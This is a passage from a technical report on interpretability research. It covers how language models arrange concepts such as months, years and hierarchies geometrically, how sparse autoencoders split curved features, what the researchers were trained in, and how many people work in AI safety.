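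1. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their overlap, which is 2 − 2g(d²).
2. When d is small, this is approximately −2g′(0)d². A short step of length d in the feature therefore becomes a step of length cd in activation space, where c = √(−2g′(0)).
3. Any path can be cut into short steps, so its total length is multiplied by the same c.

The value of c is 1 for the circle in the table above and about 2.16 for the loop with three waves, so the waves more than double the length available for separating the counts. The ripples don't affect the result, since the hypothesis concerns only nearby values. The theorem doesn't apply to hierarchies, because isolated points have no continuous paths between them.

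Modell and colleagues tested the idea on colours and dates in an OpenAI embedding model and on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, an early language model. The years appeared along a curve in almost perfect order, with recent years more spread out. When the researchers measured time as the logarithm of the years remaining until 2019, when GPT-2 came out, distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences in time. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is 4.6 times as long as the one from 1900 to 1910. Dates fitted an ordinary circle with a correlation of 0.97, and colours fitted less well.

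The correlation for the logarithmic scale is weaker evidence than it looks, because Modell and colleagues introduced the scale after equal spacing had failed. For the embedding model, simple distances fitted only after they restricted the activations to a few dimensions, and the dimensions they discarded often had structure too. They say the method needs a reasonable guess about the feature's distances, which is hard to make for something like emotions.

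### Why sparse autoencoders break up a curve

A sparse autoencoder describes activations with separate directions, so it has to approximate a curve in pieces. The training penalty, which grows with the sum of the coefficients, is lower when it uses many directions. If a feature lies on a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder has four directions at right angles, a point midway between two of them needs coefficients of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41. With twelve directions, 30 degrees apart, the midpoint needs 0.52 each, a total of 1.04. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty.

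Gurnee and colleagues found ten such entries for the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between 45 and 65, and so on, with the ranges widening as the count grew.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can handle a curve or surface. In capture, a small fixed group of entries reconstructs the whole curve or surface, using no more entries than the number of dimensions it spans. In shattering, different entries cover separate stretches. In dilution, many overlapping entries are active together, and no small group is sufficient. They prove that capture is possible if a suitable group exists, the reconstruction is accurate and the entries overlap little. For a curve in six dimensions, the overlap between any two entries must be less than 1/11. The proof applies to an ideal method of choosing coefficients, which a trained autoencoder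 may not match.

They trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each known curve or surface, they chose entries one at a time and measured how much of the shape the chosen entries could reconstruct together. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more entries than dimensions in the shape, as expected under dilution. When the concept was calendar years, many entries responded to the last digit, so they were active once a decade, while others carried information about the decade.

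This helps explain why autoencoders trained from different starting points find different features, since they may divide the same curve at different places. It also explains why steering with one dictionary entry can fail, because moving far along a single direction leaves the curve. But the divisions aren't always arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, perhaps because the count starts at zero on every line of text, whereas a circle has no natural place to start.

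Bhalla and colleagues regrouped the pieces using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets. They used it to estimate which entries tend to switch on together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for the influence of all the others. The resulting groups included ones for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as a previously unknown one for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Grouping entries by comparing their directions worked much worse, although the test covered only three concepts with three entries each. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround until someone designs autoencoders that find curved shapes directly.

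### Does this refute the linear representation hypothesis?

The circles and the counting curve contradict the claim that every feature is a single direction, if "day of the week" and "character count" are each one feature. A defender could reply that character count is really ten features, one for each range. Gurnee and colleagues accept that both descriptions are correct, up to the autoencoder's reconstruction error, but consider the curve much simpler. The list of ten also leaves out that these features can only take the combinations of strengths found along one curve, whereas separate features should be able to take any combination. An activation with both "35 to 55" and a much higher range fully active would not correspond to any possible line of text.

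The broader hypothesis, which allows flat subspaces as well as directions, survives. In Modell and colleagues' version, an activation is a sum with one term for each feature present, and each term is a strength times a unit vector in that feature's own subspace. The unit vector can change with the feature's value. If each feature's unit vector is fixed, the hypothesis reduces to the one-dimensional version.

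This version is harder to refute, because every curve lies in some flat subspace, even if that subspace is the whole space. It is informative only if the subspaces are small, interfere little with one another, and combine by addition. The character count fits these conditions well, since it takes up six dimensions and removing them affects little besides line breaks. The hierarchies fit less well, since they take up 150 to 250 dimensions per domain. A network that stores features in a way that no division into subspaces can separate would be a clear counterexample. Bhalla and colleagues cite a possible counterexample from 2024, when Csordás and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older design, store sequences non-linearly.

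Changes of context complicate matters further. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) measured how about 1,000 words move in activation space when a prompt asks about, for example, the feelings they evoke. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance in these movements, so one fixed vector for "feelings" is a rough approximation. But the hypothesis does not require a single fixed vector, because the prompt may activate different features for "funeral" and "spoon", each with its own direction.

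Whether a result supports the linear representation hypothesis also depends on which changes of coordinates we consider harmless. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ on this point. If any invertible linear change is harmless, as it is for predictions at the last layer, then loops remain loops and a curve that spans six dimensions still does, but right angles and relative lengths can change. The perpendicular hierarchies and the stretched-out recent years therefore both depend on the choice of inner product. The ordinary inner product is a natural choice for the OpenAI embeddings, because people compare embeddings by their cosine, but it is an additional assumption for the years in GPT-2.

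## Why do concepts take these shapes?

Models with different designs and training objectives arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve. The obvious thing they have in common is their training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the cause in one of that text's simplest statistics, how often each pair of words occurs close together.

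### From word counts to vectors

They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which are much simpler than language models. A word embedding model gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context, and training gives similar vectors to words that often occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur within a few words of each other, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall frequencies. The theory uses the statistic

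Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

It is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 0.67 if they do so twice as often. It always lies between −2 and 2.

Training word2vec approximately amounts to choosing word vectors whose inner products match the table M as closely as possible. The best choice comes from M's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that multiplication by M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives every word one coordinate. The word vectors therefore vary most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues.

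### Twelve months on a circle

Finding the eigenvectors of a large table normally takes a computer, but symmetry can make it easy. Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and March have the same value as November and January. The 12 × 12 table is then a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front.

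Take a table with 1 for a month with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring months and 0 for all other pairs. Number the months from 0 to 11, and try a wave that completes j cycles per year, vₘ = cos(2πjm/12). Multiplying by the table adds to each entry half the sum of its two neighbours. Since cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, the result is

vₘ + ½(vₘ₋₁ + vₘ₊₁) = [1 + cos(2πj/12)] vₘ.

The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + cos(2πj/12). The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so most frequencies give a pair of coordinates. These waves are called Fourier modes.

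| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Coordinates | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.866 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.134 | 2 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | – |

The constant mode in the first row gives every month the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape. The next pair puts month m at an angle of 30m degrees on a circle of radius 0.56, which spaces the twelve months evenly in calendar order. Other weights that depend only on the interval produce the same waves with different eigenvalues. The once-a-year circle comes first when co-occurrence falls steadily as the interval grows.

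The circle is only part of the shape, because the months in this example span ten dimensions and the two leading directions account for 37% of the variance. In the full space, January is as far from March as from July, because both pairs have an entry of 0. The distances differ when only the two leading directions are plotted. Adding a third direction, from the twice-a-year waves, bends the circle into the saddle shape of a Pringle crisp.

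Real months are closer to a plain circle. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured them in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The once-a-year pair had eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, and the twice-a-year pair had 0.88 and 0.76. Exact symmetry would make the two values in each pair equal.

### What the proof covers and how it fares on language models

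The proof applies to a version of word2vec that minimises the squared difference between the inner products and M. It assumes exact symmetry and enough dimensions to fit the whole table. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative when M is computed from Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues show that the waves still appear if the positive and negative parts of M each have the symmetry. Their predictions usually get the overall size of the shape wrong but the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves about right.

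No theorem extends the result to transformers, so Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with activations in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776", and fitted the theory's free parameters to Wikipedia counts. The months formed the predicted circle, and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted curve. For US states, the leading directions in Gemma and in a related embedding model varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts if co-occurrence depends on distance. These comparisons are mostly visual. For the states in Gemma, they also left out the leading direction, which separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest.

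Context is one way in which the two kinds of model clearly differ. Word2vec gives "May" a single vector that mixes the month with the verb, which distorts the circle. In Gemma, the distortion faded from layer to layer when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

Years don't wrap around, so their waves have frequencies that aren't whole numbers, and the leading waves trace an open curve. Faster waves with smaller amplitudes add ripples, as in the character-counting curve. A linear probe can still read the year, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that for evenly spaced points on a loop, the error with R frequencies is at most about 0.61/R of the variance, or 6% with ten.

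The symmetry is only approximate for years. The two world wars put kinks in the curve, presumably because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Modell and colleagues found a larger departure: GPT-2 spreads out recent years, although under the symmetry equal intervals should look alike. The theory could accommodate this by measuring time on their logarithmic scale, but we would then need to explain why co-occurrence follows that scale.

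The proof doesn't cover the character count, because no word in the text stands for "42 characters so far" and the count therefore has no co-occurrence statistics. The same algebra still applies to the count's shape, because any set of vectors whose inner products depend only on how far apart they are around a loop can be built from sine and cosine waves.

### Why the circle survives without the months' own statistics

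If the circle came only from how often months occur with one another, erasing that information should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues say they tested this by removing every sentence in which two months occur together. In practice they edited the table, setting every entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for words that occur together as often as expected by chance. Deleting sentences would also have changed how often the months occur with other words.

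If the vectors fitted the edited table exactly, the months would not form a circle. But with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, and their inner products closely matched the entries the researchers had erased.

The proposed explanation is that the time of year affects how often many words occur, not just the names of the months. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In the model, each seasonal word is most common on its own peak date and rarer away from it. If words otherwise occur independently, the table entry for two seasonal words depends only on the interval between their peaks, so their full table is circulant. Its main eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the number of entries for pairs of months stays fixed at 144.

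Suppose 1,200 words have peaks spread evenly over the year, and the matrix entry for any two words is 0.1 times the cosine of the angle between their dates. The once-a-year pair has an eigenvalue of 0.1 × 1,200/2 = 60, of which the twelve months contribute 0.6. Setting the entries between months to zero shrinks their circle by about 1% and leaves their order unchanged, because the other 1,188 words still determine each month's position.

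Adding ten strongly seasonal words to a table that otherwise contained only the months was enough to recover the circle. Adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it, as expected if the added words have to carry information about the season. This is good evidence about word embeddings, but Karkada and colleagues did not train a language model on altered text.

### From calendar shifts to any symmetry

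Moving every date forward by a month is one kind of symmetry, and Storan and colleagues extend the result to many others. They use groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo without leaving the set. The twelve calendar shifts form a group, and so do the rotations of a ball. The theorem applies if M is unchanged when the same operation moves both words.

The possible shapes then come from the group's irreducible representations. A representation assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. It is irreducible if the only subspaces that all the matrices preserve are zero and the whole space. For calendar shifts, the main examples in real coordinates are rotations of a plane, in which a shift of one month is a turn of 30 degrees, 60, 90 and so on. These rotations produce the circles in the table above.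 In general, the words' coordinates are entries of such matrices multiplied by scale factors, which depend on the text and set the size of each shape.

The order of the operations may also matter. Storan and colleagues studied the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales, using a group of operations that shift chords up or down and swap major with minor. A symmetric table with 19 free numbers reproduced 82% of the variance in the chords' co-occurrence. In the leading plane, shifting a chord by a semitone is a turn of 150 degrees. A fifth is seven semitones, or 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Chords a fifth apart are therefore neighbours, and the plane contains the "circle of fifths" from music theory.

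Their most ambitious example is the night sky. Earlier in 2026, Berdnikov and Liokumovich had reported that language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere when asked which ones are close together in the sky. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects, the theorem predicts coordinates called spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart to waves on a circle. The first three are the x, y and z coordinates of each object, which form the sphere itself and should be the largest part of the pattern. Five quadratic ones, such as xy and x² − y², should come next, followed by seven cubic ones.

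Storan and colleagues reanalysed the published activations and found the higher harmonics in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the first four directions matched the first-degree harmonics and the next four matched the second-degree ones, whereas exact symmetry would give three and five. This is partly because the leading direction mostly separates stars from constellations. The activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 with the predicted first-degree coordinates and 0.73 with the second-degree ones, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 after shuffling the objects.

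These results show that the activations have approximate rotational symmetry, but they don't show that word counts caused it. Inner products that depend only on the angle produce spherical harmonics whatever their origin, and a model might have learned the positions from tables of coordinates. The evidence about text comes from four astronomy books. Storan and colleagues selected them from 24 because objects close together in the sky tended to occur together in them. The cosine similarity was 0.55 for the first degree, against 0.22 after shuffling. Selecting books this way favours a high first-degree score, so the second degree is a fairer test. Its score was 0.39, just above the 0.35 that shuffled data reached 5% of the time. The much larger Wikipedia sample showed no relation between co-occurrence and position in the sky.

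### Two explanations of hierarchies

Nava and Wyart (2026) use a similar argument to offer a rival to Park and colleagues' account of hierarchies, which derives the right angles from what adding a concept's vector should do. Their paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, starts from the fact that words close together in WordNet's tree of concepts tend to occur together more often. On average, the statistic M falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the tree.

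The consequences are easy to work out for a tree of seven words, in which "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Let M be 1 for a word with itself, and halve it with every step along the tree. The four largest eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector does |
|---|---|
| 2.64 | Gives all seven words the same sign |
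| 1.5 | Separates the three plant words from the three animal words |
| 0.75 | Separates "flower" from "tree" |
| 0.75 | Separates "bird" from "fish" |

One can check the second by hand. If the plant words have the value 1, the animal words −1 and "organism" 0, the row for "plant" yields 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 0.25 − 2 × 0.125 = 1.5, and each of the other rows also yields 1.5 times its own word's value.

Nava and Wyart prove that in any regular tree where M decreases with distance, the leading eigenvalue for a broad split is at least as large as the one for a finer split. The directions of greatest variance therefore divide the tree from coarse to fine.

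The same example produces nearly right angles, although nobody put them in. If a concept's vector is the average of the vectors for its word and everything below it, the step from "organism" to "animal" makes an angle of about 92 degrees with "organism". The step from "animal" to "bird" makes one of about 93 degrees with "animal". The two explanations therefore differ as follows:

| | From the function of concept vectors | From co-occurrence |
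|---|---|---|
| Step from broad to narrow concept | Exactly perpendicular, apart from noise | Nearly perpendicular, even without noise |
| Order of directions by variance | No prediction | Broad splits first |
| Simple word embeddings | No prediction | Same geometry as in language models |

Nava and Wyart tested the order on trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 starting concepts. The leading directions matched the theory much better than those for shuffled words, both in word2vec-style vectors and in the fixed output vectors of Gemma 2B, the kind Park and colleagues had studied. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was still better than chance but much weaker.

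The angles can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Nava and Wyart applied Park and colleagues' estimator to Gemma's vectors and to artificial vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. Both sets gave angles close to 90 degrees for true pairs of broad and narrow concepts, and clearly different angles when a random concept replaced the broad one. The comparison with random concepts doesn't show that the angles reflect meaning, because a random concept usually doesn't contain the narrow one. In the seven-word example, the group of all seven words contains the arbitrary group of "organism", "plant" and "bird", and the angle between the two groups is still 83 degrees.

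The co-occurrence account fits more of the evidence, since it also predicts the order of the splits and their appearance in simple word embeddings. Nava and Wyart conclude that function does not drive the geometry, but their experiments can't establish this for language models. They did not add concept vectors to a model to see what changed, and a model trained to predict words might come to use an arrangement that word statistics produced. Training language models on text with altered co-occurrences would test the cause more directly.

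## What were the authors of these theories trained in?

The theories in the previous sections use category theory, extremal combinatorics and the representation theory of groups, which few people study outside mathematics departments. Logicians and pure mathematicians wrote some of these theories, but Atticus Geiger, first author on the main work on causal abstraction, has a doctorate in linguistics.

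### Who counts as trained in logic or pure mathematics?

A researcher counts here as trained in logic or pure mathematics if they have, or are working towards, a doctorate in mathematical or philosophical logic or in a field of pure mathematics such as algebra, topology or number theory. A doctorate is a crude test of what someone knows, but this report is about employment for people who have spent years on research in these fields and might otherwise have looked for academic jobs in them. A first degree in mathematics therefore doesn't count, even though it covers much of what the theories require.

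Complexity theorists are harder to classify. They prove theorems about what computers can and can't do efficiently, as rigorously as mathematicians do, but they mostly work in computer science departments. A doctorate in complexity theory counts as computer science here, although it arguably belongs with logic, from which the subject grew.

Few universities award a doctorate called "logic", so logicians usually graduate in philosophy, mathematics or computer science. One has to look at their theses and publications, rather than the name of their department, to recognise them as logicians.

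### An unfinished count

The table covers ten works discussed in earlier sections and counts each author once. Four are on causal abstraction (Geiger and colleagues; Geiger, Harding and Icard; Sutter and colleagues; and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*), three are on superposition (Hänni and colleagues; Adler and Shavit; Garg and colleagues), and three are on geometry (Gurnee and colleagues; Karkada and colleagues; Storan and colleagues). The rows group authors by the field of their degree, not the topic of their thesis.

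| Field of doctorate | Causal abstraction | Superposition | Geometry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure mathematics | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Applied mathematics or statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Physics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Computer science | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Checked, but field not found | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not checked | 14 | 7 | 13 | 34 |
| All authors | 18 | 9 | 15 | 42 |

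This original count covers ten hand-picked works and is mostly unfinished. The zeros for physics and applied mathematics mean only that none of the eight people checked is known to have a doctorate in those fields, and the other numbers are minimums. Even a complete count would describe only these ten works. Because they were chosen for their theorems, mathematicians presumably make up a larger share of their authors than of interpretability researchers as a whole.

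The field is unknown for two of the eight. The superposition paper lists Kaarel Hänni's affiliations as Cadenza Labs and Caltech, which don't establish a degree. Wes Gurnee finished a doctorate at MIT while working with Dimitris Bertsimas and Max Tegmark, but his profile, *Wes Gurnee*, from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, doesn't give the field.

The four people whose fields are known for causal abstraction are Thomas Icard and three of his students. Icard's doctorate is in philosophy. His Stanford University page lists Geiger (linguistics, 2024), Duligur Ibeling (computer science, 2024) and Jacqueline Harding (philosophy and symbolic systems) among his recent and current doctoral students. The column therefore reflects this group more than the subject as a whole.

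The 14 authors not yet checked include Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull, who wrote *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. They work in London for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and their paper uses category theory throughout, but neither fact shows what their doctorates were in.

Two people are known to have degrees in logic or pure mathematics. Classifying people by thesis subject instead would raise the count to three, because Ibeling would move from computer science to logic, or to four if Icard is also counted, which is arguable.

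### Logicians in other departments

Icard is the philosopher who publishes in logic. He was in the Master of Logic programme at Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC) from 2006 to 2008, according to the ILLC's *Thomas Icard III*. He then moved to Stanford's philosophy department, where the logician Johan van Benthem advised him. The ILLC published his dissertation, *The Algorithmic Mind: A Study of Inference in Action* (2014), in its own series.

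His early papers are clearer evidence of training in logic. Stanford University's *Thomas Icard* lists work from 2011 and 2012 on provability logics, which formalise what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. One of these papers is about "interpretability logics", which use "interpretability" in an older sense. One formal theory is interpretable in another if a translation turns everything the first can prove into something the second can prove. Causal abstraction also depends on a translation between two descriptions, but that translation has to preserve the effect of interventions.

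In 2025–26 Icard taught courses on mathematical logic, metalogic and mechanistic interpretability. He also directs a centre for logic and the philosophy of science, according to his Stanford Law School biography. He is spending 2026–27 at the interpretability company Goodfire, working full-time on the science of interpretability. Leaving him out of a count of logicians because of his department would be misleading.

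Ibeling's case is clearer because the thesis is about logic. *Probabilistic causal logics* (Ibeling, 2024) studies formal languages for statements about causes, such as "if B₂ were fixed at 1, C would be 1" for the three-comparison circuit. Some statements hold in every causal model, for instance that a variable fixed at 1 has the value 1. An axiomatisation is a list of axioms and rules from which one can derive exactly the statements that hold in every model. Ibeling gave one for deterministic causal models, the kind that Geiger and colleagues use for neural networks.

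The thesis also covers how hard it is to tell whether a set of such statements is consistent, that is, whether some causal model makes them all true. For deterministic models the problem is NP-complete. A solution can be checked quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in general.

When the statements are about probabilities, the problem is still NP-complete if they only add them. If they also multiply them, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in the real numbers, which is probably harder. Multiplication is hard to avoid, since even "A and B are independent" means P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

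Ibeling then combined probability and causation in three languages of increasing strength. The weakest can describe only observations, the next can also describe the effects of interventions, and the strongest can also describe what would have happened if things had been different. In almost every causal model, each language can express more than the one below it. Observations therefore almost never settle a causal question without added assumptions. Yet testing consistency is equally hard in all three languages.

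The first of these results helps explain why networks suit causal theories. Researchers can intervene on a network directly, so they don't have to argue for the extra assumptions needed by an economist who has only observational data.

Many statisticians describe causes with potential outcomes, such as a patient's blood pressure with and without a drug, and don't model the mechanism in between. Ibeling's thesis also shows that every such model is an abstraction of a structural model, which has explicit mechanisms.

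In *Causal Inference as a Logical Problem*, Icard (2024) told a logic seminar that causal inquiry raises new versions of old questions about axioms, definability and complexity, and that logic offers tools for clarifying causal inference. The people known to have worked in logic work on the interpretability theory that most resembles it.

### Mathematicians who changed subject

Dmitry Vaintrob, one of the three equal first authors of the superposition paper, came from a much more distant field. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Dmitry Vaintrob* page lists a 2016 doctorate from MIT, past membership of the institute's School of Mathematics and a specialism in Lie groups, groups of continuous symmetries such as rotations. The *ESP Biography* from MIT ESP, a teaching programme at the university, lists him as a mathematics graduate student in 2012.

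Vaintrob's project at the institute was about toric varieties, which are shapes defined by polynomial equations. The structure of each shape can be read from a lattice of points. A known correspondence translates algebraic information about such a shape into topological information that respects the lattice. Vaintrob wanted a version that replaces the lattice with a non-commutative group, in which the order of operations matters.

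None of this appears in the work on superposition. Lie groups appear in the geometry of representations, since the rotations in Storan and colleagues' theorem about the night sky form a Lie group, but Vaintrob worked on a different theory. He presumably contributed skill at finding definitions and proofs more than knowledge of particular theorems.

Posing the problem may have been the larger contribution. Adler and Shavit credit earlier work by Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Hänni with introducing the task of computing many ANDs in superposition, and call it groundbreaking. That work gave Adler and Shavit a clear problem to prove results about.

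Joshua Batson is the corresponding author of the study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters. The host of the podcast *What's Your Problem* introduces him in the episode "Inside the Mind of an AI Model" as a research scientist at Anthropic who has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT and did biological research before joining the company. The host doesn't say in the introduction whether the mathematics was pure or applied, so Batson's place in the table is provisional.

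The character-counting study reflects both parts of this background. Its mathematics is mostly linear algebra and waves, and its evidence comes from experiments. Gurnee and colleagues compare the dictionary entries for ranges of character counts to place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location. They also note that the ranges widen as the count grows, as often happens when animals perceive numbers.

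Batson (2026) draws the comparison with biology more broadly in *Interpretability*, a talk from August 2026. He says that networks before training resemble physical systems, which one can model with field theory and random matrices, while trained networks are more like organisms, with many accidents of history as well as robust structures. His team has traced some of what it found to particular vectors, subspaces and matrices, but he says there is no strong theory of how the data, the model and the training procedure produce them. He presents open problems that he considers suitable for mathematical analysis. He was speaking to mathematicians and had reason to make the subject attractive to them, but the gap in theory is real. For instance, the co-occurrence results in the previous section have proofs only for simple word embeddings.

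### How much mathematics do the results need?

Writing a proof can require more knowledge than following it, so the last column of this table is a judgement about the second.

| Result | Mathematics used | Where people usually learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of constructive abstraction | Sets and functions | First-year course |
| Any algorithm fits any network that solves the task | Countable and uncountable sets, continuity | Undergraduate analysis |
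| Intervention algebras | Algebraic laws and structures | Undergraduate algebra |
| Abstractions as natural transformations | Monoidal and Markov categories | Graduate study |
| Universal AND | Probability bounds for random sets | Undergraduate probability |
| Lower bound for networks that never err | Counting | First-year course |
| Lower bound for networks that sometimes err | Kolmogorov complexity | Graduate computer science |
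| Width needed for linear readout | Rank bounds, Turán's theorem | Advanced combinatorics |
| Months on a circle | Eigenvectors of circulant matrices | Undergraduate linear algebra |
| Chords and stars | Representations of groups | Advanced undergraduate or graduate algebra |

Sutter and colleagues proved the theorem that has caused the most trouble for causal abstraction. It is among the easier theorems, and a good student could follow the proof after a course in analysis. The difficult part was asking what the definition permits when the maps are unrestricted.

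Geiger and colleagues use algebra in their work on intervention algebras. They prove a representation theorem, which shows that anything obeying certain laws has the same structure as some familiar object. The textbook example is Cayley's theorem, which shows that every group has the same structure as a group of permutations. In causal abstraction, the familiar objects are hard interventions on some set of variables.

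*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* requires more preparation. It treats a model as a collection of processes that one can connect end to end or place side by side, and defines an abstraction by how it behaves under those connections. The definition does not refer to neurons, so Lorenz and Tull can also apply it to quantum circuits, with a circuit acting on qubits as the low-level model and an ordinary causal model that explains it as the high-level one. In 2025, Englberger and Dhami independently described abstractions as natural transformations. Lorenz and Tull show that this definition, once corrected, covers only the stricter case in which individual mechanisms must match. They can show this because their more general definition separates mechanisms from the questions one asks of a model.

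Much of the mathematics of superposition is undergraduate probability, but the lower bounds require further training. Garg and colleagues prove theirs by combining Alon's theorem about tables of low rank with Turán's theorem about graphs. A strong undergraduate could check each short step, but it takes specialist knowledge to know that the two theorems exist and fit together.

That knowledge may no longer have to come from a specialist, since the same three authors relied on AI for the final proofs of their uniqueness theorems.

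Adler and Shavit's counting argument is elementary if the network never makes a mistake. To allow for errors, they use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. From their background reading in complexity theory, they also know which improvements would be surprising. Their construction works only if few features are active at once. They point out that if a single layer could compute any list of m′ ANDs on all inputs, with a number of neurons that grows more slowly than m′/log m′, this would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that no algorithm finds a perpendicular pair in a large set of 0/1 vectors much faster than by comparing all the pairs. Someone without this training might spend months looking for such a layer without realising that it would refute the conjecture.

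The geometry of features draws on spectral theory, the study of eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and much of it is standard for physicists and engineers. Karkada and colleagues find, for example, that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between two dates. If the dates are closely spaced, each eigenvector becomes a function f of time, and the eigenvalue equation becomes

∫ exp(−|x − y|/σ) f(y) dy = λ f(x),

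where σ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls. Differentiating twice removes the integral and leaves

f″ = −k² f, with k² = 2/(σλ) − 1/σ².

The solutions are sine and cosine waves, and solving for λ gives

λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²).

Slow waves have a small k and therefore the largest eigenvalues, so the broad curve dominates and the ripples are small. Someone who has taken a course in differential equations can follow all of this.

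Storan and colleagues need more algebra because the order of their operations can matter. Their group for the 24 major and minor chords has four irreducible representations of dimension one and five of dimension two. This list is complete because, by a general theorem, the squares of the dimensions of all the irreducible representations add up to the number of operations in the group, and here 4 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 24. The algebra therefore gives all the building blocks for the chords' coordinates before any chords are counted.

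The larger group also gives a sharper prediction than shifts alone. If shifting all chords up or down together is the only symmetry of the co-occurrence table, the table has 26 free numbers: seven for pairs of major chords, seven for pairs of minor chords, and twelve for mixed pairs. Such a table reproduces 83% of the variance in Bach's chorales, barely more than the fully symmetric table, which has 19 free numbers. The extra symmetry therefore removes more than a quarter of the free numbers with almost no loss of accuracy. It also implies that the circles of major and minor chords have the same radius, which does not follow from shifts alone.

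## Who pays for this work, and how many posts are there?

Technical AI safety, which includes interpretability, employed about 600 people full-time in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The 2025 figure is the sum of rough staff estimates for 68 organisations. The field had been growing by about 21% a year, which would bring it to roughly 750 people in 2026.

Ten of those organisations work mainly on interpretability. Together they had about 122 staff, a fifth of the total:

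| Employer | Type | Estimated staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI company | 40 |
| Goodfire | Interpretability company | 29 |
| Transluce | Non-profit | 15 |
| David Bau's group | University | 12 |
| Max Tegmark's group | University | 5 |
| Five others | Mixed | 21 |

These numbers are crude. The list gives each organisation only one subject, so it counts all 40 people at Anthropic as interpretability researchers and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind has an interpretability team. The list also misses many academics. Of 954 AI safety papers counted for 2026, only 150 had backing from a specialist safety organisation or funder. But the AI companies don't seem to have a much larger safety workforce than the list shows. Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single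 transatlantic flight.

People who work on the three theories usually hold jobs with broader descriptions, as Icard does at Goodfire and Batson does at Anthropic. Few employers advertise specifically for theorists, and the best documented of those that do is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how a network will behave by analysing its weights, without running it on large numbers of inputs. The three-neuron network that computes the larger of two positive numbers is small enough to show the difference. Suppose its inputs are now independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so that they can also be negative, and we want to know its average output. We could run it on many random inputs and take the average, which is called sampling. Or we could calculate:

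1. Before ReLU, the three neurons' totals are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁ and x₁ + x₂. Each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.
2. If z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π). For σ = √2, this is about 0.564.
3. The output is half the sum of the three neurons' activations, so its average is 1.5 × 0.564, or about 0.846.

Sampling would take about 350,000 runs to get the same answer with a typical error of 0.001.

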